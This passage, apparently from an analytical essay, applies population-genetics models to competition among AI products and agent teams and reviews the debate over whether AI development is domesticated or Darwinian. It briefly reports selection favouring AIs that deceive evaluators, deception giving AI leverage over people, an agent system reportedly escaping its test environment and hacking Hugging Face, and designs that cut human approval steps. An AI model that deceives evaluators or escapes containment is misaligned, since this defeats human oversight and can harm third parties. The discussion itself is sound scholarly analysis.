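With two traits and ν = 1/2, the multiplier is 1/2. A tolerant design that loses almost nothing to copying errors would then overtake the demanding design, even if the tolerant design's best possible rate were only 60% as high. With perfect copying, ν is zero and the multiplier is 1, so the demanding design wins.

Perfect copying does not make up for small numbers, though. Every copy in the lottery among six groups was perfect, and one design still took over by chance within a few generations. Digital storage offers some protection, because people can bring back a design that has disappeared from the market, but only if someone has kept the file and realises that the design failed through bad luck.

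Borrowing parts can spread a good idea faster than copying whole teams, but it makes it harder to tell which collective a success belongs to. Suppose three of six products have a good checking routine (z = 1) and three do not (z = 0). The three without the routine then copy it, and no product leaves the market. If each product counts as its own descendant, all six have the same fitness, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero. The average of z still rises from 1/2 to 1, but all of the increase comes from the term for changes between parent and offspring.

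Alternatively, each imitator could count as a descendant of the product it copied. If each of the three originals has one imitator, the originals have a relative fitness of 2 and the imitators 0. The selection term is now 1/2 and the other term is zero, although the same thing has happened in the market.

This alternative count is reasonable if the imitator adopts the whole team design, but if it takes only one routine out of fifty, it makes more sense to treat the routine as the thing that multiplies. Routines might then undergo strong selection while whole products undergo very little.

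### Counting versions instead of brands

Six brands might include thousands of versions, user configurations and candidates that companies test but never release. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the blogger bturtel points out that developers run millions of experiments and fine-tunes (rounds of further training on an existing model), each producing slight variations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly propose treating model variants as genetic material. One can infer from these remarks that the relevant population of AI collectives could be much larger than the number of brands.

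The inference is sound for some collectives. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ways of organising an agent team, keeps the best and makes new variants of them. This is selection among groups, and the company could run many generations before releasing a product. Hammond and colleagues mention research in which prompts and whole agent architectures evolve, and they think such methods could make behaviour change even faster.

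But testing many candidates does not remove chance if the company keeps only one. If 1,000 equally good candidates each have an even chance of solving any task, the best will typically solve about 36 out of 50, or 72%. With 5,000 tasks, the best will solve only about 52%. A company can therefore reduce the role of luck by testing candidates on more tasks, as long as those tasks resemble the work customers need done.

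Selection inside a company also differs from selection among companies' products, because the company's tests decide which candidates survive and customers see only the winner. Those tests may reward the wrong traits. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, selection will favour deception as well as genuine ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement.

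If six companies used similar internal tests, their products could all change in the same direction for years without any product replacing another. In Price's equation for the six products, this change would appear in the term for changes between parent and offspring, though an observer might mistake it for selection among products.

Versions that belong to the same company may also disappear together. Suppose the 600 collectives in the earlier lottery belong to six companies with 100 each, and each company uses only one of the two designs. If chance eliminates three companies and the survivors double their collectives, the typical shift in a design's share is 22 percentage points, the same as with six collectives. If each company instead has 50 collectives of each design, losing three companies does not change the shares. Having many versions therefore protects a design from a company's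 bad luck only if several companies use that design.

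## The view that designers, not selection, set the direction

AI products can change in a steady direction even if selection among them is weak, because people decide what goes into each new version. Yudkowsky similarly credited most of a company's complex features to the people who designed them. On this view, a long trend can occur with six products, or even one, because a product can improve without another failing.

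Price's equation can account for both selection and designers' changes. Suppose the agent teams in three products pause for human approval 12 times per job, and those in the other three pause 8 times, an average of 10. Customers slightly prefer caution, so the cautious products have an expected relative fitness of 1.1 and the others 0.9. Selection alone would raise the average by 0.2 pauses in one generation. But if designers at all six companies remove three pauses over the same period to save time, the average falls to 7.2, even though selection favours caution.

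### Why foresight makes a process less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich give the fullest philosophical defence of this view in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think the conditions are too easily met to predict much. They prefer the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places an evolving population on several scales, from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones.

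Some of these scales concern inheritance. In a clear case, offspring inherit only from a few parents, so lineages form a branching tree. Companies borrow from rivals and from older products, so lineages merge as well as branch. Clear cases also change mostly in small steps, whereas engineers can replace a whole system with one designed from scratch.

Growth without reproduction is another marginal case, and Boudry and Friederich give empires as an example. An AI product whose market share rises from a tenth to a half is similar, because it has grown but has no descendants unless someone builds another product on the same pattern.

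Godfrey-Smith also uses a scale for how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident. The lottery among six groups would score zero because survival there had nothing to do with design. The lottery among 600 groups would also score zero, so the scale does not measure the effect of small numbers. Boudry and Friederich mention the scale but do not apply it to AI.

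Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference between design and blind evolution. In blind evolution, variants arise whether or not they are useful, and the environment then sorts them. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Aircraft designers, for example, rely on aerodynamics as well as trial and error. People can also use foresight to choose which variants to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters more than foresight in producing them. Even if variants arise at random, a person with a goal can keep different ones from those that would have survived in the wild.

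### Domesticated products in a competitive market

The usual test of domestication in biology is whether people control reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other language models.

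Domestication can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions. He starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on selection being blind. They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

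Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that competition may force companies to build things nobody wants by pointing to aviation, which became much safer in a competitive market. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators imposed standards, and engineers learned from accidents. Business failure also played some part. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

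The example suggests that a market can influence products without much selection among them. Once other airlines knew what had gone wrong at Pan Am, they could improve their security without more airlines having to go bankrupt. AI companies might likewise remove a feature because they expect customers to dislike it. Customers would then influence the direction as much as designers do. But the change would not depend on products replacing one another, so it could happen even with few competitors or generations.

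Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to steer than aircraft. Its uses are so varied that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, and engineers do not fully understand how trained models work. Boudry and Friederich deny that either problem makes selection blind, because people still decide which systems to keep.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a letter by Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The letter condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which Boudry agrees with them that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous and supports banning their release. He disagrees with them about how close such systems are.

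One of Boudry's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents over many rounds. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described such methods as moving towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and that performance on them largely determines which agents produce successors. He therefore counts the system as domesticated, even though a language model writes the new versions.

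The three had also objected that domestication presumes central control, whereas thousands of users copy, modify and choose among versions of models that anyone can download. Boudry answers that thousands of people also shaped medieval crops and dog breeds, often without planning to, and that their differing wishes produced many kinds of dog. Agent teams should diversify in the same way if users want different things. But if nearly all users dislike interruptions, their separate choices could steadily reduce the number of approval requests without anyone intending it.

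Another disagreement is about the traits people are breeding for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that a cow's milk yield does not affect a farmer's control over the cow, whereas greater intelligence in an AI could weaken human control. Boudry responds that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. That comparison is weak for agent teams because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run code and use other people's computers.

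In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion and not wait for certainty. They also argue that breeding can go wrong while people are still in charge. Evaluators can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. If a team fails disastrously in one job out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 jobs will miss the fault 99% of the time. Deception could then give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.

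In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that judging by behaviour is nothing new, since breeders worked from visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genes. He also objects that precaution can lead to deaths. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine over blood clots, though COVID caused far more of them. Neither point makes a rare fault easier to find. Breeders cannot select against a fault they never see, so chance may decide whether the surviving products have it. With six products, one that survives by chance could pass the same hidden fault to most of its successors.

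A commenter on Boudry's post cited an incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that people cannot always contain their agents, but it is not yet evidence of evolution in the wild, which would require escaped copies to keep reproducing and to meet Lewontin's conditions.

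### Breeding and design

Domestication can mean breeding or design, and having few candidates affects the two very differently. A breeder chooses among existing candidates, so progress depends on how many there are and how much they differ, but a designer who understands the problem can make the improvement directly. Boudry draws a similar contrast between traditional breeding and gene editing.

Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve and a breeder can measure it perfectly. On average, the best of six candidates will be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it. Adding candidates therefore brings diminishing returns. To go further, the breeder has to make new variants of the winner and choose again, which takes another generation.

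The difference is greater when an improvement needs several changes at once. Suppose an agent team works much better with a separate reviewer, a shared error log and a rule for settling disagreements, but one or two of these alone do nothing. A designer who knew why the three belong together could add them in an afternoon. If each appears independently in one candidate out of 100, all three appear together in one out of a million. A breeder would then need about 1,000 rounds on average to find all three with 1,000 new candidates per round, and about 167,000 rounds with only six per round. Choosing the best candidate in each round would not speed this up, because a team with only two of the changes performs no better than one with none.

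Few AI developers know that much. Boudry and Friederich compare developers, whose trained models are opaque, to plant breeders, who still sometimes bombard genes with radiation and see what grows. An agent team's organisation is easier to inspect than the model inside it, since roles and rules may be in files that people can read and edit. But a sensible-looking rule may have unexpected effects once many agents follow it. Developers are therefore likely to design a few promising teams and then test them to see which works best.

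Design reduces the need for many competitors, but it does not rule out accidents of history. If one company's chief designer happens to favour a strong lead agent and the other companies copy the idea, all six products may adopt it before anyone has tested the alternative. Designers who read the same research or ask the same model for advice may also make the same mistake. The change would then look like a well-supported trend because all six products made it, even though it was based on a single judgement.

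### Harris's tree of programs

In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, and people act as breeders by allocating computing power. Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, with each program leading to the successors it might design. Biological mutations can be reversed, at least approximately, but no line of descent on this tree returns to an earlier program.

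Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ its fitness, and Qₙₘ the probability that it designs program n. The amount of program n in the next generation is:

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

The sum runs over all possible parents. People control f but not Q, so they can refuse to run a bad successor but cannot make a program design a good one. This limits Boudry and Friederich's view that choosing matters more than the source of variation, because if every available successor is worse than its parent, choosing among them cannot produce an improvement.

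A program's own fitness can also be a poor guide to its value. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from equal amounts, A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. After three generations, B's lineage is larger by a ratio of 4 to 3, and that ratio then doubles every generation. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The exponent cannot rise from parent to child, because the parent's descendants include all of the child's.

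Harris's proof that average fitness converges on its highest reachable value, f\*, relies on locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original program and produce only copies of themselves. The minimum probability that a program produces a locked copy is η.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose η is 10% and f\* is 2. Take the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 as one group and all other programs as the rest. The locked group grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Programs in the rest with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. Unlocked programs may be fitter than 1.9, but at least a tenth of their successors join the locked group, so they contribute at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times their own number to the rest. The locked group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so the average fitness converges to 2.

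Locking matters because a weaker safeguard gives a much weaker guarantee. If each program has a 10% chance of leaving a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee a long-run growth factor of only a tenth of f\*. The highest reachable value is also limited by which programs the original AI and its descendants can design, so it can be lower than the best conceivable value.

### If only a few lineages exist

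Harris tracks amounts of each program deterministically, so a lineage with a tiny share of the population never disappears by bad luck. If it has the highest exponent, it still wins but takes longer. Real populations consist of whole products, and a small population could behave quite differently.

In the example of A and B, B's lineage makes up a quarter of the population after one generation, which is one product in a market of four. If that product's maker goes bankrupt that year, the better lineage ends before its advantage appears. People who judged products by their results so far might even shut it down.

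Locking is less reliable in small populations too. In the deterministic model, a 10% chance of a locked copy means that exactly 10% of a program's successors are locked. If the best program leaves only two successors, there is an 81% chance that neither is locked. A locked copy can also be lost after it appears. In the simple model of groups replacing one another, a copy that starts in one of six groups and multiplies 10% faster than its rivals takes over about 21% of the time. In Harris's model, a locked copy with the same advantage over every rival would be certain to win.

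Because the tree has no path back to a lost program, losing one also means losing everything that only its descendants could have designed. Fitness might still converge, but only to the highest value that the surviving lineages can reach. Two reruns from the same starting program could therefore settle at different fitness levels, the same kind of contingency that the six-group lottery produced.

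Harris leaves out ways developers can get around this. His tree does not allow programs to merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, but a company can copy a good routine from a failed rival. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's also makes it possible to return to an old design after its descendants have disappeared.

### What human-AI wholes would need

Harris assumes that the programs reproduce. But the competitors in a market are usually mixtures of software, staff, customers and working habits, and it is less clear that these mixtures reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey studies how separate organisms become parts of a new individual, as when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks what would have to happen for people and AI to form such an individual.

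Rainey argues that a human-AI composite would itself need descendants, and that Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for composites as wholes. Having people reproduce and software be copied separately would not be enough. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he describes a simple way to meet the condition. When people have children, the contents of the parents' AI devices are copied to the children's devices, so each new human-AI pair resembles the old one.

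Today's large language models mostly persist without descent, as Rainey describes it. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but each system continues instead of producing offspring. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which changes acquired during life carry over to later generations. This persistence fits the view that designers set the direction, because a product can improve for years this way without taking part in selection among products.

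Businesses have a similar limitation. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He thinks AI could change that if a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, and training and decision-making methods became part of a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit people and recreate much of the original organisation. Market competition could begin to favour the human-AI businesses that most reliably produce others like themselves.

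This would partly remove the obstacle Yudkowsky identifies, that nobody can duplicate a chief executive when a company splits. An accounting firm's agents might assign the work, train new staff and decide which clients to accept. If 200 new firms adopted the same system and hired people who followed its routines, they would resemble the original far more than ordinary spin-offs do. If they bought only the software and organised everything else themselves, they would copy the software without reproducing the firm.

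People might still decide which businesses to copy, so selection among them need not be blind. But this selection could change the position of the people inside them. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep staff according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. He compares the staff's possible future to that of the free-living bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. Those bacteria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus.

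## How strong selection must be when few groups compete

If AI collectives do reproduce, as teams, products or whole businesses, the better design may still lose by chance. The simple population genetics model behind the earlier figures for groups that replace one another also shows how large an advantage a design needs to overcome chance. The model treats each group as a single unit, so it leaves out conflicts between members and improvements that designers make along the way.

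### The Moran process

Patrick Moran introduced the model in 1958. The population always contains N groups, each belonging to one of two types. At each step, one group produces a copy of itself and a group picked at random disappears. The same group can do both, which changes nothing. A group of the first type is r times as likely to reproduce as a group of the second. N steps make one collective generation.

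Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, calculate the chance that the first type takes over the whole population. If that type has j of the N groups, j rises by one when one of its groups reproduces and one of the others disappears, and falls by one when the reverse happens. A rise is r times as likely as a fall, whatever j is. With a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), 52.4% of the steps that change j favour the better type. The process is therefore like repeatedly tossing a slightly biased coin, with each toss changing j by one until one type has every group.

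The result follows from the quantity r^−j, whose average stays the same from one step to the next. A gain for the first type divides it by r and has probability r/(1 + r). A loss multiplies it by r and has probability 1/(1 + r), and the two effects cancel exactly. The contest ends with j equal to N or 0, so the quantity ends at r^−N or 1. If the first type starts with i groups and takes over with probability P, then:

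r^−i = P × r^−N + (1 − P)

Solving for P gives:

P = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N)

When r = 1, the types are equally good and P is simply i/N.

If each type starts with half of the groups, the better design's chance of taking over, P, reduces to 1/(1 + r^(−N/2)). With six groups and a 10% advantage, r³ is 1.331 and P is 1.331/2.331, or about 57%. With 100 groups and the same advantage, r^50 is about 117 and P rises to 99%. Among six groups, a design that multiplies twice as fast as its rival takes over 89% of the time, because 2³ is 8 and P is 8/9. The table gives P for an even split and the advantage the better design would need to take over 95% of the time.

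| Number of groups (N) | 1% advantage | 10% advantage | 50% advantage | 100% advantage | Advantage needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.7% | 57.1% | 77.1% | 88.9% | 167% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 72.2% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 34% |
| 100 | 62.2% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6.1% |
| 600 | 95.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

New designs usually start in a single collective, which makes chance even more important. A newcomer among five collectives has a 20% probability of taking over if it is as good as the others, 24% if it is 10% better, and 16% if it is 10% worse. If these better and worse newcomers appeared equally often, about 40% of their takeovers would make the population worse.

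Among 100 collectives, a newcomer that is 10% worse takes over only about 3 times in a million, while one that is 10% better takes over 9% of the time. The better newcomer takes over less often than it would among five collectives because it has more rivals to replace, but almost every takeover would be an improvement.

The model lets any group replace any other, but the odds can stay the same when competition is local, as it is between rival coding products. According to the isothermal theorem, stated in 2005, the same formula holds when groups can replace only their neighbours, as long as every group is equally exposed to replacement apart from differences in fitness. Keller and Uğurlu found a gap in the original argument and proved a more general version.

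### When selection outweighs drift

For small advantages, the number of groups and the size of the advantage matter only through their product. Let s be the advantage, so that r = 1 + s. When s is small, r^N is close to e^(Ns), and the chance of winning from an even split becomes:

P ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Ns/2))

The better design wins about 51% of the time when Ns is 0.1, 62% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 10. A better design that starts in one group of a large population is about Ns/(1 − e^(−Ns)) times as likely to take over as a newcomer that is no better than the existing designs. This ratio is 1.05 when Ns is 0.1, 1.6 when it is 1, and 10 when it is 10. Biologists therefore use the rule of thumb that selection outweighs drift when Ns is well above 1.

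In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) found a similar transition in a population of 100 where copying errors kept reintroducing both variants. Selection's influence on which variant was common grew most steeply around Ns = 1.

In real populations, the N in this rule should be the drift effective number, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population, such as one following the Moran process, with the same amount of drift. In the earlier example of 600 collectives owned by six companies that each use one design, Ne is 6. A design with a 10% advantage that starts with half the population then wins about 57% of the time, but it would almost certainly win among 600 independent collectives.

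The rule is less accurate when N is very small, because Ns can then be well above 1 only if the advantage is large. With six groups and a twofold advantage, Ns is 6 and the approximation gives a 95% chance of winning from an even split, but the exact figure is 89%. Replacing s with the natural logarithm of r, which is 0.69 for a twofold advantage, makes the even-split formula exact.

A new design can disappear even when Ns is high. One that multiplies twice as fast as its rivals and starts in one of 100 groups has an Ns of 100, yet it disappears half the time. The risk is greatest at the start, when the first change in the number of groups using it has a one-in-three chance of eliminating it.

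The order of events also matters. Keller and Uğurlu mention that some versions of the model reverse the selection procedure. In one possible version, a random group disappears first and the survivors compete to fill the gap. With only two groups, the lone survivor always fills it, so the better design wins exactly half the time, however large its advantage. In the standard model, a twofold advantage would win 67% of the time. With six groups, split evenly at the start, the same twofold advantage wins 84% of the time in the reversed version and 89% in the standard one. With 100 groups and a 10% advantage, both give 99%. A precise figure for a handful of AI products therefore depends on details such as whether a new product pushes out an old one or fills a gap the old one left.

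### Gains and noise over several generations

A contest between two designs ends when one has taken over. If the designs are equally good, this takes 3.7 generations on average when six groups start evenly split, and about 69 when 100 groups do. Directional selection can continue after that only if new variation appears.

For a trait that varies by degree, animal and plant breeders predict the change with the breeder's equation:

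R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* defines the selection differential, S, as the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of that difference that offspring inherit. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation gives the selection intensity, which can be compared across traits.

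The intensity depends on how many candidates there are. If a trait follows a bell curve and only the highest of n groups becomes a parent, the expected intensity is:

n × ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of x. The integral averages x over every value the highest group might have, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 groups all fall below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for a group of any rank. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected gap between the best and worst groups as 2.326 standard deviations for five groups and 5.015 for 100. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the best group's expected distance above the mean is half that gap, or 1.16 standard deviations for five groups and 2.51 for 100.

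Suppose teams' agents spend an average of 20% of their working time checking one another's work, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across products, and new products inherit half of their parent's difference from the average. If every new product copies the one whose agents check most, the average rises by about 2.3 points per generation with five products and 5.0 points with 100.

The equation assumes that offspring fall back towards the previous generation's average, which keeps rising. If new companies instead fell back towards a fixed industry norm, the total gains would be limited, as in the earlier example of imperfect copying.

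Customers are unlikely to choose a product only for how much it checks. If checking has a correlation of 0.2 with success, the most successful of five products is expected to check only 0.23 standard deviations more than average. With a heritability of one half, the average is then expected to rise by 0.12 standard deviations per generation. But the winner might happen to check unusually little. The heritable differences have a standard deviation of √½, or 0.71, and relying on one parent produces random changes in the average of almost that size.

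The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of generations, while random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of that number. After four generations, the expected gain among the five products is 0.47 standard deviations, but the typical random change is 1.4. The trait would end up lower than it started more than a third of the time, even though selection favoured it throughout. The expected gain would match the typical random change only after about 37 generations.

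If the 20 most successful of 100 products became parents, the proportion selected would still be one in five, and the expected gain per generation would be similar, at 0.14 standard deviations. Random changes would be much smaller, at about 0.16 standard deviations per generation, because the luck of 20 parents partly cancels out. After four generations, the trait would be lower than at the start only about 4% of the time. For a trait with a weak effect on success, a larger population therefore helps mainly by reducing noise.

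Both calculations assume that the products vary equally in every generation. When all five products descend from one parent, the variation has to come from changes that developers make to the copies. Hledík and colleagues point out that selecting too strongly can increase the immediate response to selection but reduce the long-term response, because the population loses diversity.

### How much information selection can supply

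Yudkowsky's point that selection supplies few bits of information matters more when few groups compete. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. Selection has cut 16 possibilities to 2, which takes three halvings and so supplies three bits.

If one of N groups founds the whole next generation, choosing that group provides at most log₂ N bits of information. With five groups, that is at most about 2.3 bits per round, or 9.3 bits over four rounds. This is enough to pick one team design out of 625, but far too little to specify several pages of instructions.

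Even nine bits would require the best group to win every round. Hledík and colleagues measure the information that selection actually supplies by comparing the outcome with a neutral baseline, in which survivors are a random sample. The measure is lower when evolution could easily have gone differently under identical conditions, so contingency reduces it. For a newcomer that takes over with probability P, the number of bits is:

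P log₂(NP) + (1 − P) log₂(N(1 − P)/(N − 1))

The formula gives zero bits for a newcomer with no advantage, whose P is 1/N, and the full log₂ N bits for one that is certain to take over. Among five groups, a 10% advantage in the Moran process gives only 0.007 bits, because the newcomer's chance of taking over is so close to what it would be with no advantage. A twofold advantage gives 0.35 bits. Among 100 groups, a 10% advantage gives 0.18 bits, about 26 times as much as among five.

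The limit of log₂ N bits applies to choosing a single parent. If a new design combines parts of two parents, five groups give ten possible pairs, and choosing among these pairs can supply up to 3.3 bits. Developers who borrow from several rivals could therefore gain somewhat more information from each round, although they would also need to work out which parts made those rivals successful.

Biologists have disagreed about how fast information can accumulate in whole populations. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) revisits Worden's 1995 result that selection typically adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues argue that some earlier limits were too strict because they ignored chance. In their analysis, the maximum rate is proportional to the population size, N, times the variation in fitness. Weak selection can add up to N bits per unit of that variation,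 while the strongest possible selection adds only one. A population of 100 can therefore gain much more from weak, sustained selection than a population of five.

Yudkowsky also estimated that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of useful information, but he withdrew the figure after his own simulation failed to reproduce it. The estimate concerned how much information selection can protect from copying errors, so its withdrawal does not affect the limit on a single choice.

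A finished design can contain less information from selection than it appears to. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a model in which the effect of every part of a genome depends on every other part. Evolution starts from a random sequence and stops when any single change would lower fitness. For a genome of 5 million sites, it stops after only about 17 improvements. Selection then opposes a change at any site, even though almost all sites still have their original random values.

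By the same formula, a team design with 100 settings, each with four options, would stop improving after about six changes. An engineer who then tested the settings one at a time would find that every change made the team worse, and might conclude that competition had tuned all 100. Real designs probably have fewer interactions than the formula assumes, since many instructions can change without affecting the rest.

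Peck and Waxman also propose measuring information from observable traits instead of genes, which would make it possible to study selection on groups. They suggest that groups may hold much more information than individuals because groups can be more complex.

Even if selection among a few groups supplies little information, it can affect which complex designs remain common. Jablonski argues that selection among species is generally too slow to build a wing, but may determine how many winged species survive. Likewise, competition among a few AI products might not produce an elaborate system for resolving disagreements between agents, but it could determine whether products with such a system stay on the market.

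### Why small numbers favour steady designs

Small numbers can also change which design selection favours. Rice showed that types whose success varies less have an edge, and John Gillespie had described a simple form of this effect in 1974. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, gives Gillespie's formula for effective fitness:

effective fitness = w − variance/N

Here w is the average number of offspring, and the variance measures how much the number of offspring differs among individuals of the same type within a generation.

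The penalty arises because a group's extra successors also increase the total from which its share is calculated. Suppose five of six collectives always leave one successor, while the sixth leaves either two or none with equal probability, so that all six average one. If the sixth leaves two, it has two of seven successors, or 28.6%. If it leaves none, it has 0%. Its average share is 14.3%, down from 16.7%. Among 100 collectives, the same odds would reduce its expected share only from 1% to 0.99%.

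An erratic design can therefore win in a large population and lose in a small one. Suppose one design always leaves one successor, while an erratic design leaves three 40% of the time and none otherwise, for a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.16. By Gillespie's formula, the erratic design has an effective fitness of 1.18 among 100 groups but only 0.84 among six, compared with 1 for the steady design. The two are equal at about 11 groups.

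*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) describes simulations that support the general prediction. Agents that evolved in small populations came to prefer safer strategies, while those in large populations did not. But the effect was about half as large as Gillespie's formula predicts. Halving the penalty in the example gives the erratic design an effective fitness of 1.02 among six groups, slightly above the steady design's. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than the exact number of AI products at which the bias would change the winner.

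If two designs have the same average success, the steadier one has an advantage, s, that is inversely proportional to the population size, N, so Ns is the same at every population size. A larger population weakens the advantage but gives it more generations to act, so a smaller population does not necessarily make the steadier design more likely to win. Population size matters most when a steady design competes with one that does better on average. For example, a company that risks its whole business on every release might do well in a market of 100 products and badly in a market of six.

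Later research found that chance can favour cooperation too. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (2016) finds that cooperators can win even when a model without chance predicts that they will lose. Cooperators allow the environment to support more individuals, and the larger population is harder to invade because it varies less at random. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) finds that selection can also reverse when the environment supports equal numbers of both types, because one type's interactions make its number of offspring more variable. Small populations can also favour harmful behaviour, because a group with few rivals gains noticeably from harming one of them.

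### Turnover and drift among species

Drift among species also depends on turnover, the rate of speciation plus the rate of extinction. In *Species selection and random drift in macroevolution*, Chevin (2016) modelled species as units that split and go extinct at random, and found that drift is stronger when turnover is higher. Turnover also affects selection, especially in small groups of related species. Two types of species can increase in number equally fast on average and still differ in fitness because one speciates and goes extinct more often.

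Gillespie's formula helps explain this. It subtracts a penalty from expected growth, equal to the variance divided by the number of groups. Over a short period, a species' expected contribution to growth is its speciation rate minus its extinction rate, and the variance is the sum of the two. In a comparable AI market, companies might copy 30% of products with one design each year and shut down 20%, while copying 15% of products with a second design and shutting down 5%. Both designs grow by 10% a year, but their turnover, the sum of the two rates, is 50% for the first and 20% for the second. With six products, the penalty is 8.3 percentage points a year for the first design and 3.3 for the second, which gives the second an advantage of 5 points. With 100 products, the advantage is only 0.3 points.

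Faster turnover allows more rounds of selection per year, but it does not by itself improve a better design's odds, because the Moran formula does not depend on time. If every birth and death happens twice as fast, the contest ends in half the time with the same chance of each result. Faster turnover does let developers try more new designs in a given number of years.

Higher turnover can weaken selection if the additional closures are unrelated to quality. Suppose that each year companies copy 25% of the products with an ordinary design and 30% of those with a better one, while both kinds are equally likely to close. The better design then has a 20% advantage per generation, and if three of six products start with it, it wins about 63% of the time. If a funding crisis doubles the rate of closures and new companies fill the gaps by copying 50% of the ordinary products and 55% of the better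 ones, the difference is still 5 percentage points a year, but the advantage per generation falls to 10% and the chance of winning falls to 57%.

Replacement can also reduce the differences between groups that selection needs. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species*, studied local populations that die out and are refounded by individuals from surviving populations. Founding a population from a few individuals adds a chance effect similar to drift. In one of his models, frequent refounding can keep populations alike even when no individuals migrate between existing ones.

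Slatkin gives a formula for the number of equally common variants that would be as diverse as the actual mix. With 100 populations, each refounded from a single survivor, and a 1% chance of mutation in each generation, the formula gives about ten variants if a tenth of the populations die out per generation and about two if half do. AI collectives might lose variety in the same way if new ones mostly copied a few survivors.

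The time between replacements also affects how well selection among groups can compete with selection inside them. Rice's *A genetical theory of species selection* (1995) describes this competition between species and the individuals within them. The power of species selection depends on how many generations of individuals pass between speciation events, how often the trait mutates and how many individuals found a new species. Some lineages split often enough for species selection to matter for traits that mutate about once in a million generations. Body size generally changes too readily. Complex traits are better candidates, and Rice suggests that selection among individuals may assemble them while species selection helps them last.

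By analogy, competition among AI products is more likely to affect features that are hard to change, such as a design built around a single lead agent. If operators rewrite a team's checking rules every week, the rules may change many times before one product replaces another. Any advantage the original rules had would then have little effect on which rules were common a few years later.

Drift can also change the course of later selection. Jablonski gives the example of sea snails, whose larvae travel long or short distances depending on the species. If chance changes the proportion of species with each kind of larva, the rate at which new species form may change too. Similarly, if the surviving AI products happened to be those with public team instructions, rivals could copy them more easily and later designs might spread faster.

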